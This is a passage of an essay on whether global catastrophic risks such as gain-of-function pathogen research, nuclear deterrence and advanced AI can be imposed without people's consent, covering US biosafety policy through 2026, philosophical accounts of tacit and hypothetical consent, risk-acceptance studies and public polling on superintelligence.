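The best-known dispute about that power concerns a grant for research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where scientists combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Critics think the 2014 pause should have stopped this work and the 2017 panel should have reviewed it. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment did not make it more transmissible. The NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the review requirement applied.

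The dispute became much more bitter after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. In December 2024 a House subcommittee's majority report concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the minority thought a natural origin was still plausible. One of the eight experts the GAO interviewed was sure "beyond a reasonable doubt" that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic. Another thought a laboratory accident was possible, and the other six identified no outbreak that had definitely come from this research.

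In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy that would have combined the review of enhanced pandemic pathogens with the review of research that others could misuse as a weapon. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy covered more experiments than before, though fewer than officials had first proposed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus in an interview with the New York Times, but he was disappointed that the public would get little detail about risky experiments (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

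Universities were preparing to follow the new rules from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

### The order of May 2025

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (Executive Order 14292, 2025) accused the previous administration of recklessness. It directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy, due within 120 days, was in place. It also ordered an end to federal funding for such research in China and other "countries of concern".

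At the signing of the executive order, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk.'" The order called for a public source of information about the research but gave the public no vote on any experiment. Like other executive orders, it created no right that anyone could enforce in court. Its opening paragraph mentions the danger to American citizens, although a pandemic would also kill people in other countries.

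In July 2025 the NIH suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to Sara Reardon's report in *Science*, although that disease spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics. Britschgi (2025) reported in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that even opponents of gain-of-function research disliked the list of suspended projects. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright alleged that NIH officials responsible for virology had not reported the dangerous projects they funded, and that dozens of experiments were continuing on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses, which had prompted the suspension.

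### What the 2026 policy bans and what it reviews

The replacement appeared on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers any biological agent and asks what an experiment might do to it. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

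- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms from mirror-image versions of natural molecules;
- disrupting useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

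The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as serious damage to farming or an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, so changing a harmless laboratory microbe in one of these seven ways would not be enough.

| Kind of research | Federal funding |
| --- | --- |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to the same outcomes and consequences | Allowed only after an independent body reviews it to ensure that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
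| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Banned |
| Other research abroad that could threaten health or security, in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the funding agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work |
| Purely computational research, even if it designs new agents | Allowed, unless it involves a person, institution or country of concern |

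The line between banned research and research that needs review is hard to draw. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but the policy does not define a "substantial risk". An experiment with a 5 percent chance of making a flu virus more transmissible might fall on either side. The policy also opens by describing research that nobody should do "in any circumstance", yet a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the possible harm.

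Researchers must first state in writing whether their proposal meets either definition. If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law. The independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 days for some emergencies and matters of national security. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not covered.

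If a funded experiment unexpectedly produces a more dangerous pathogen, the researchers must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years, which are heavy penalties for a university that depends on NIH funding.

An independent body reviews the research but only makes recommendations, and the funding agency still makes the final decision. Bhattacharya's argument that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own projects is therefore true only of the review. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, kept the flagged projects on hold until the government had set up the review body (due within 90 days) and issued detailed guidance (due within 120 days).

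### Could safer research teach the same things?

Some critics of gain-of-function research accept that it can be useful but would permit it only if no safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. They favor developing vaccines that work against many strains, finding faster ways to make vaccines, studying weakened viruses or using computer models. Defenders reply that these methods can suggest a virus might become able to cause a human pandemic, but that only gain-of-function experiments can prove it.

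Even if the defenders are right, the experiment's benefit depends on whether governments need proof before they prepare. It could save many lives if they would act only on proof, but if strong indirect evidence is enough to justify stockpiling a vaccine, the experiment adds danger and improves preparation very little.

Gain-of-function research might help scientists monitor H5N1 in American cattle. The GAO counted 41 human cases linked to dairy herds from 2024 to December 2025. Scientists are checking the virus for mutations that might let it spread between people, and the ferret studies identified some candidates. Seven of the GAO's eight experts agreed that gain-of-function research had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental.

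They split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. One who believed it had helped said scientists had used it to test whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. One who disagreed said that developers respond to diseases found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there. This is a weak record for research that its defenders justify mainly by its benefits. But basic research often takes a long time to become useful, and a vaccine that draws on twenty earlier studies may not depend on any one of them.

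No single database collects reports of laboratory accidents, and institutions do not have to report every incident to the government. Some researchers therefore doubt that anyone can reliably compare the risks of the research with its benefits. Others point out that regulators in other fields routinely make such comparisons with incomplete data.

### The people who could catch it

Anyone could die in a pandemic, so everyone has a stake in these experiments. The Congressional Research Service observes that experts on both sides invoke the public's well-being, although the public has had little part in the debate. Both sides are relying on something like hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked.

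Actual consent would require people to know which experiments are under way. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services gave other federal officials information about risky projects and their safety measures but did not publish all of it. Food and Drug Administration officials said nobody required them to. Officials at two other agencies supported publishing more, such as the number of proposals agencies had rejected as too risky.

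Complete openness would also be dangerous, because a detailed description of how a laboratory made a virus more contagious might help someone repeat the experiment. The public therefore can't safely be as well informed as a patient deciding about an operation, who can ask the surgeon anything. The government could still publish how many such projects it funds, what they are for and why reviewers approved them.

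Under the 2026 policy, the independent body must publish an annual report on its recommendations and the names of its members. The policy also encourages institutions to put local residents on their own committees. That would give people near a laboratory in Wisconsin a say, for example, but a pandemic could kill people in countries with no such laboratory and no seat on any committee.

### Complaints about the 2026 policy

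The day after the release, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the definitions were broad, the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was ambiguous, and the penalties were high. It warned that the resulting bans would leave the country less prepared for infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told the news service of CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

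The immunologist Gigi Gronvall went further, telling Reardon (2026) in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that she thought the government intended "to put a chill on" all kinds of infectious disease research. She also pointed out that researchers do experiments because they don't know the results in advance. This is a serious problem for a rule that depends on predicting results. A careful scientist may abandon a harmless study if a wrong prediction could cost the whole university its grants, while a careless or dishonest scientist can still predict that nothing will go wrong.

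Lipsitch, who supports tighter control, thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The tuberculosis projects suggest his concern is reasonable. The 2025 order used nearly the same seven outcomes, and officials had already applied them in ways that both supporters and opponents of the research found hard to understand.

The government replies that earlier rules were complex and subjective. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) presents the policy as a single clear standard and stresses that it does not prohibit essential medical products. A rule that covers all pathogens has an advantage over a list, because the next dangerous virus may not be listed. But it relies on the good judgment of the people who apply it, and they had little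 guidance when the policy appeared.

### Where federal money stops

All the American policies from 2014 to 2026 restrict only what the government will pay for. According to the first footnote of the latest policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by US entities would need "additional statutory action". The 2025 order had set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding, but the July 2026 policy still left private research for a working group to explore.

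The policy reaches some private work indirectly. A university that receives federal life sciences grants must check all its research, including projects that a company or foundation pays for, and report any dangerous gain-of-function research to its main federal funder each year. An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. The policy warns that an institution that doesn't may be ineligible for federal funding later, but this gives a company that never intends to apply little reason to comply. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

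A separate law does bind private laboratories. Anyone who possesses listed pathogens or toxins must register with the government and have a safety and security plan, and violations carry penalties. But a company could avoid those rules by working on an unlisted pathogen.

Congress has considered stronger measures, but some would still cover only federally funded research. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a board with the power to block risky projects that seek federal funding. This board would be more independent than a body that only makes recommendations. A draft safety policy that NIH (2026) published in August would also apply as a condition of its grants.

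The United States has even less control over research in other countries. It can refuse to fund a laboratory in China, and the 2026 policy "encourages global cessation" of the research, but foreign governments and companies remain free to pay for it. Strict American rules might even move some experiments to places with weaker rules. A funder that withdraws a grant also loses whatever influence it had over safety in that laboratory.

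The pauses and reviews are still good evidence that people need not simply put up with global risks. The US government treated a small chance of a worldwide disaster as enough reason to stop scientists without proof that their work had caused one, and it now requires some of them to justify their experiments in advance. But it approves these experiments on behalf of people it does not represent, and it reviews only those it might fund. If a European foundation had funded the ferret experiments in Rotterdam, the American funding rules would not have applied, and Fouchier's team would have needed approval only from the Dutch authorities, who had already given it a permit.

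## Does living with a risk amount to consenting to it?

One defence of imposing a risk on everyone is that people have already agreed to it by their conduct. Most adults know that nuclear weapons exist and that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and they still go to work, raise children and vote on other issues. If this conduct counts as tacit consent, the objection that people never consented fails for any risk they have lived with for long enough.

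The idea is older than any of these risks. In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke argued that people who had never promised to obey a government still had a duty to obey it, because they gave tacit consent by using its territory, whether they owned land there, took lodgings for a week or merely travelled on the highway. But he thought that someone who had consented only tacitly could give up their land and leave, either to join another country or to start a new one where nobody lived. He also thought that parents could not bind their children, who had to decide for themselves when they grew up.

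The Scottish philosopher David Hume objected in 1748 that most people had no real option to leave. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages cannot simply move abroad. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man stays only because he would drown if he jumped, so his staying does not show that he accepts the captain's authority.

Silence can be real consent. In the 1970s the American philosopher A. John Simmons described a board meeting at which the chairman proposes to move the next meeting to another day and asks whether anyone objects. Members who say nothing have agreed, because they know that the chairman is asking for their agreement, have a real chance to refuse, and would suffer little by refusing. If he told objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, nobody would take silence for agreement. Simmons also distinguished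 consent from approval. I may be glad that my neighbour borrowed my ladder even if I never gave permission.

### A risk nobody can leave

Global risks meet none of Simmons's three conditions. People often do not know that anyone is seeking their agreement. Few people outside virology had heard of the ferret experiments before newspapers reported them. Nuclear weapons are well known, but no nuclear state has told the world that it will treat silence as consent.

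People at risk also have no real chance to refuse. A board member can change the date of a meeting by objecting, but the farmer in Paraguay is just as exposed to nuclear war if she and her government object. Leaving is even harder than it was for Hume's peasant, who with luck might have saved enough to sail abroad. A few remote places might escape the worst of a nuclear war or a pandemic, but eight billion people cannot move to them.

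People who never march or write to their representatives about a risk may still object to it. They may have other worries, or expect that protesting would achieve nothing. A defender might reply that protest is easy in a democracy, so people who stay silent must be content. By that reasoning, they would also have consented to every pothole and every corrupt official they had not marched against.

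Future people are the clearest case, since they can neither know about today's decisions nor refuse them. Some philosophers think it is confused to ask for their consent, because nobody could get it for anything, including their conception. If so, future people cannot object merely that they did not consent. But it is equally confused to say that they have accepted the risk, and on Locke's view their ancestors could not accept it for them. Everyone born since 1945 is in much the same position as Hume's sleeper, because nuclear weapons already existed by the time they were old enough to have an opinion.

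### Reading acceptance from accident records

Another approach is to infer preferences from what people do over many years. Economists call these revealed preferences. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the idea to dangerous technologies. He thought that society finds an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial and error, so historical records should show where the balance lies. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) explains that Starr assumed accident records would reveal consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them would last long enough to predict what people would accept in future.

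For each activity, Starr estimated the risk as deaths per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars per person per year. He plotted one against the other, with separate curves for voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, and involuntary ones, such as exposure to the dangers of electric power. He also compared miners' wages with their accident rates. He drew three tentative conclusions:

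- People accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The risk they accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.
- They seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

If the cube rule held, people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit (2³ = 8), which would help anyone promoting a dangerous technology with large benefits.

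Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and could not reproduce the rule. A power of 1.8 fitted the voluntary activities best, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by only about 3.5. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the last point arbitrarily, because he had not assigned any benefit to natural hazards. Without it, the other three gave a power of about 6, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 64. Otway and Cohen did not trust that result either, since moving one of the three points changes the whole curve.

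The two refitted curves also cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks depends on where along them one measures it. Otway and Cohen agreed that people probably accept more risk when they can control or avoid it, but considered any particular ratio speculative.

Even the data point for electricity was doubtful. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's recorded output instead and got only about $100, even though their figure also included gas and sanitary services. They did not claim their figure was right. But if accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in the benefit changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

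The result for miners depended on a similar choice. A miner's wage pays mostly for the work and partly for the danger. Suppose the basic wage is $2.00 an hour, and miners earn $2.50 in one mine and $3.00 in another that is twice as dangerous. The total wage is 20 percent higher for double the risk, so risk seems to rise with nearly the fourth power of the wage. But the payment for danger has doubled from 50 cents to a dollar, just as the risk has. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour from the real wages, the relationship between risk and pay was roughly linear instead of cubic. They also noted that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, despite having fewer accidents.

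Starr based his yardstick on graphs in which more people travelled by car or plane as travel became safer, until the risk was close to that of disease. But disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford cars.

Starr presented his results cautiously and insisted he was describing a historical balance, not recommending one. Otway and Cohen worried more about readers who treated his numbers as laws of human behaviour.

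Even a perfect curve would be weak evidence of consent. Nobody chose to have earthquakes, so deaths from natural hazards cannot show a preference for them. Starr also considered the Vietnam War and found that its risk, as seen by society as a whole, was close to the average risk from disease, while the army was conscripting young men and huge crowds were marching against the war. His method counts a risk as accepted if the deaths continue, whether or not the people in danger want them to stop. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff later argued that what people put up with also depends on their other options.

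If Starr's first finding is even roughly right, it counts against using voluntary risks as precedents. That people accept far more danger when they choose it themselves does not mean they have agreed to let someone else impose it.

### Asking people instead

Fischhoff and four colleagues tried a more direct method in a survey published in 1978. They asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organization, about 30 activities and technologies, from food colouring to nuclear power. Participants judged whether the present risk of each was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be. If it was too high, they estimated how many times safer the activity would have to become. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

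| Judgment of the present risk | 1978 survey | 2013 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too high | 50% | 26% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Could be higher | 10% | 8% |

In the earlier survey, people found the risk too high in half of their judgments, although they had lived with most of these activities for years. Driving illustrates the difference between using something and accepting its dangers. In 2013, participants who had just rated the risks of the activities thought driving needed to be nearly eight times safer, and those who had just rated the benefits thought it needed to be nearly five times safer. Americans kept driving, presumably because most had no other way to get to work.

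By 2013 most judgments were favourable. Fox-Glassman and Weber think that growing familiarity with the risks may have contributed, but also that many of the activities had become safer. Unlike the 2013 group, the 1978 participants were also fairly uniformly liberal and environmentally minded, and both samples were too small for a precise comparison. If familiarity alone made people more tolerant, that would be a reason to trust their tolerance less, because getting used to a danger does not reduce it.

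The surveys also give little support to Starr's link between benefit and accepted risk. In 1978 people tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial, but the correlation was weak (0.31 to 0.42). In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant correlation.

Participants in both surveys rated every activity on nine characteristics, such as how well science understood the risk and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. Two factors, unknown risk and dread, explained most of the variation. A dreaded risk is catastrophic, likely to be fatal and hard to control, and in the newer survey dreaded risks were also involuntary. Dread accounted for 21 percent of the variation in 1978 and 37 percent in 2013. Nuclear power had the highest average scores for dread and involuntariness and the lowest for control.

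Neither survey covered nuclear arsenals, pathogen research or AI, but all three have most of the features that people dread. In the 2013 survey, people rated the activities they dreaded more as riskier, but dread did not significantly predict how much risk they found acceptable. It is therefore unsafe to infer from these surveys exactly how much people would object to a global risk, and even less safe to infer that they would not object.

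### Deciding for everyone at once

Some substitute for asking people may be necessary, even if silence and statistics are poor ones. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) considers centralized decisions, in which one authority imposes risks on many people. He thinks the consent of those affected is the most promising justification for such decisions, and that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency are unlikely to tell us how safe is safe enough. But nobody can obtain actual consent from very large numbers of people, so he looks at other kinds, including what a reasonable person would agree to. Each of his three models of consent could justify more than the one before, but is also more controversial.

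A model of consent that justifies more also provokes more dispute. Tacit consent would permit more than actual consent, but only if people agreed on what silence means. Hypothetical consent could permit nearly anything, even a policy that everyone affected has rejected, as long as somebody can argue that a reasonable person would have agreed.

Hypothetical consent is most convincing when the person cannot be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably want to live, but if the patient wakes up and refuses, the surgeon cannot continue on the ground that a reasonable patient would have agreed. People at risk from AI or nuclear weapons can be asked, and some of them already refuse to accept the risk.

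Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in an online debate that individuals can consent to specific circumstances, but that the concept is much less coherent when applied to a whole society. He asked whether society had consented to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. He thinks it is a mistake to look for society's consent and would rather weigh harms and benefits. He estimates that the gains from faster technological and economic progress significantly outweigh the risk of violent disempowerment by AI, even counting only people alive now.

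Farming spread over thousands of years through countless separate decisions, so no one was in a position to ask for consent. Barnett is right that nobody held a vote on it, but companies and governments today can at least find out what people think before they go ahead. Consent is also still a meaningful idea when people haven't given it. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, and we understand what it means to say that they had not agreed to them.

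Barnett's position also rules out the defence that a society consents to nuclear weapons or AI by living with them, because he holds that a society cannot consent to anything. The case for imposing those risks then has to rest on something other than consent. Barnett accepts this, since his own case rests on the benefits.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagreed with Barnett. He thought a substantial risk of violent disempowerment could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it in exchange for AI's potential benefits, but he doubted that they had. He proposed a thought experiment in which 100 randomly chosen literate English speakers spend several months reading and questioning experts. They are then asked how much of this risk is worth taking for faster AI, and whether speeding up AI worldwide is good at all. Greenblatt asked whether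 Barnett would change his mind if the panel strongly disagreed with him.

Barnett doubted it because he expected the panel to debate policy and ethics in general, whereas he wanted to know what people prefer for their own lives, and he thinks people reason about the two very differently. He also thought a few months was too short. He said we trust people with doctorates to design vaccine policy, not people who have spent a few months reading about vaccines online. He guessed that the panel would largely defer to experts and let AI continue at roughly its current pace, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation.

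The comparison with vaccines is only partly convincing. An expert can say how often a vaccine causes a serious side effect, but patients do not need expertise to decide whether to accept that risk. Barnett's interest in personal preferences also raises Starr's difficulty, because people have never been able to buy a lower chance of an AI takeover as they can buy a safer car. Their spending therefore cannot show how much they would pay to reduce that risk.

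Greenblatt's panel would not amount to consent either. A hundred people cannot agree on behalf of eight billion, most of whom do not speak English. With a panel that small, a vote of 60 to 40 would be consistent with support from about 50 to 70 percent of the population it represents. But the panel would provide evidence about what informed people would agree to, which a claim of hypothetical consent needs.

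### What polls can and cannot show

Nobody has convened such a panel for the whole world, but many people have answered shorter questions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, organized a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything. The statement, published in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without broad public consent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious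 leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

The second condition, public buy-in, would keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. But public buy-in is weaker than consent, since it gives no individual a veto. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure agreement. If a large majority of Americans supported superintelligence, some people would consider the condition met, even if nobody had asked people in other countries, such as the farmer in Paraguay.

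The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until someone proves it safe, and only 5 percent favoured the existing course of fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 percent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop it. Another 34 percent would allow it after confirmation that it could be made safe and controlled, a condition that its developers have yet to meet.

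The institute was campaigning for a ban when it published these figures, but other pollsters have found similar views. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, in which 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 percent expected humans to keep little or no control over it. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

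The answers look milder when pollsters ask about AI in general or offer a middle option. A majority of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These findings are fairly close to Barnett's guess about the panel, though the public seems to want a bigger slowdown than he expected. On superintelligence, the largest group in the institute's survey would wait for proof of safety, which goes well beyond adding some regulation.

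Polls are most useful for testing whether people have tacitly accepted a risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority of Americans expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and that half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. Many people therefore expect a future they oppose, and an observer who saw only that they were getting on with their lives might mistake their resignation for consent.

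Polls can also cast doubt on hypothetical consent, because anyone who claims that people would agree if asked needs to explain why so many have said no. Respondents may have said no because they know too little about the technology, and a few minutes on the telephone cannot rule that out. Greenblatt's panel would be a better test, because its members would have months to learn.

Even a favourable poll does not amount to consent. People who tell a pollster they approve of a technology are not authorizing anyone to endanger them, and they have no reason to think a company will treat their answer as permission. If 90 percent approved, the other 10 percent would still not have agreed. These surveys also covered only Americans, about 4 percent of the people at risk. Using a chatbot is no better evidence of consent. Someone who asks for help with a letter has not been asked about superintelligence,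 and would face the same danger if they wrote it unaided.

An election has more authority than a poll, and Häggström proposed one in which AI risk was central to the campaigns. But voters would need parties they trusted to act on the result. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

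## Does a widespread practice show that such risks may be imposed?

Even if people have not consented to nuclear deterrence or greenhouse emissions, long toleration of these practices might show that nobody needs their consent. The argument from precedent relies on this possibility. With deterrence as the example, it has five steps:

1. Nuclear deterrence exposes everyone to a possible catastrophe without their consent.
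2. Nuclear deterrence is permissible, as decades of toleration show.
3. Building advanced AI exposes everyone to a comparable risk without their consent, and does not differ from deterrence in any way that matters morally.
4. So if building AI is wrong for lack of consent, nuclear deterrence is wrong too.
5. Therefore building AI is not wrong for that reason.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 4. But someone who is sure that building AI without consent is wrong can accept step 4 and infer that deterrence is also wrong, because step 4 links the two verdicts but doesn't determine which to start from.

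The answer depends on how confident a person is, on other grounds, that deterrence is permissible. Someone who is 90 percent sure that it is, and has no doubts about step 4, can be at most 10 percent sure that building AI is wrong for lack of consent. Someone else who starts out 80 percent sure that building AI is wrong for this reason must be at least 80 percent sure that deterrence is wrong. Doubts about the comparison relax these limits. If the first person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that some difference makes building AI wrong and deterrence permissible, they can be up to 40 percent sure that building AI is wrong.

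Ninety percent seems too high for deterrence. Kavka defended it only under conditions he did not claim real states meet, Nye defended it only if states keep reducing the danger, and McMahan and Rendall oppose it. The best reasons for permitting deterrence also make step 3 harder to defend. If a state may threaten retaliation because its enemy already has nuclear weapons, an AI company needs an equivalent reason of its own. The argument transfers easily to AI only if deterrence is permissible for some very general reason, such as that people have tolerated it.

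### The case for following precedent

The most attractive part of the argument is its demand for consistency. Someone who has lived calmly with thousands of warheads but is outraged by a new computer program may just be reacting to unfamiliarity. Regulators have been similarly inconsistent. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, reports complaints that American safety rules implied spending $30,000 to save a car passenger's life and $5 million to save a steelworker's. Meanwhile, a cervical cancer screening programme that would have saved women's lives for less than $100,000 each went unfunded.

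That is a good reason to think the regulators made a mistake, but not to think they were spending too much on steelworkers, since they could have become consistent by screening more women. Shrader-Frechette also doubts that officials must always spend the same amount per life, because people may have good reasons to want more protection from one danger than from another.

A second argument appeals to settled judgments. The American philosopher John Rawls held that we should test moral principles against the particular judgments we are most confident about, and revise whichever we trust less. Deterrence has survived decades of criticism from bishops, philosophers and mass movements, and democracies have repeatedly elected governments that practise it. If a principle about consent implies that all those voters supported a grave wrong, perhaps the principle is mistaken. This argument would be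 more persuasive if the judgment were settled among the people in danger. It may be settled among voters in nuclear states and their allies, but 122 governments voted to ban the weapons.

The third consideration is again the problem of paralysis. A strict enough standard would condemn nearly every large enterprise. Airlines carry epidemics between continents, and doctors who prescribe antibiotics help breed resistant bacteria. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He mentions the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War.

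This counts against an absolute ban, but much less against McCarthy's weaker right, which good enough reasons can outweigh. Airlines and doctors can point to how much good they do and how little danger they add. AI developers can offer the same kind of defence, but would have to show that it succeeds for AI.

### Why people put up with things

On the opposing reading, the precedents show only that wrongs of this kind are common. People may tolerate a practice because those responsible are too powerful to stop, because they have grown used to it, or because no authority could enforce a ban. Slavery was legal in much of the world for thousands of years, and few people now think this made it permissible.

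One way to judge whether toleration of a practice is evidence that it is permissible is to ask whether the practice would have ended if it had been wrong. Suppose a permissible practice would have had a 95 percent chance of lasting eighty years, and a wrongful one a 30 percent chance, because voters or courts would probably have stopped it. Someone who began 50 percent confident that a practice was permissible should become about 76 percent confident after seeing it last. But if a wrongful practice would have had a 90 percent chance of lasting, because nobody could have stopped it, the same person should be only about 51 percent confident.

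Nuclear arsenals look more like the second case. Voters in Britain could in principle have disarmed their own country, but people in Nauru had no vote in any nuclear state. In 1996 the ICJ treated the practice of deterrence as an obstacle to a customary ban, not as proof that the weapons were lawful. In its 2025 climate opinion, it also declined to treat the fact that every state emits as an excuse for emitters.

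Communities that seem to accept a risk most fully sometimes provide the weakest evidence that it may be imposed. Shrader-Frechette describes coal mining in Appalachia, where companies based elsewhere controlled 80 percent of the land and mineral rights, as well as the only jobs. Miners took dangerous work because their only alternatives were unemployment or leaving home. She adds that towns that agree to toxic waste dumps are likely to need the money or know little about the danger. If another company cited these towns as proof that people accept toxic waste, it would be relying on the people least able to refuse.

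### People accept options

A more basic objection to inferring an acceptable level of risk from what people tolerate is that people do not accept or reject risks in isolation, as Fischhoff (1994) explains in *Acceptable Risk*. They choose among the available courses of action, each with its own benefits, risks and other drawbacks. A driver may take a greater risk to pass a slow car, or avoid a smaller one by waiting to drive until long after the bars have closed. Neither choice reveals a level of risk that the driver finds acceptable in general.

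Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save his passengers five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But if a wildfire were about to overtake the taxi, the same passenger might beg him to jump. That would not show that the passenger accepts a 1 percent risk of death in general, and it would be even worse for the next taxi driver to act as if it did.

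A country that keeps nuclear weapons because it thinks disarming alone would be more dangerous has likewise accepted an option, but that does not mean it has approved a particular annual chance of nuclear war that others may impose for other purposes. Fischhoff notes that British safety regulators call a risk "tolerable" if people accept it only until a better trade-off becomes available. The word fits how non-nuclear states treated the five arsenals in the NPT, accepting them while demanding negotiations to eliminate them.

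Chauncey Starr tried to use existing risks to set a limit for new ones. In a proposal for nuclear power quoted in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), he set the upper bound at the risk people normally accept in routine living, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also proposed a far stricter design target. Applied to the whole world, the upper bound would allow a single technology to kill 800,000 people a year. For a single event that would kill everyone, it would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, or about 1 percent a century.

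Shrader-Frechette rejects the assumption behind this method, that the present ought to be like the past. Earlier generations may have imposed risks on unwilling victims, and we may have stricter duties than they did. She makes the same objection to standards based on natural hazards. People have always lived with some background radiation, but that does not make an equal dose from a factory acceptable, especially if the factory could avoid it.

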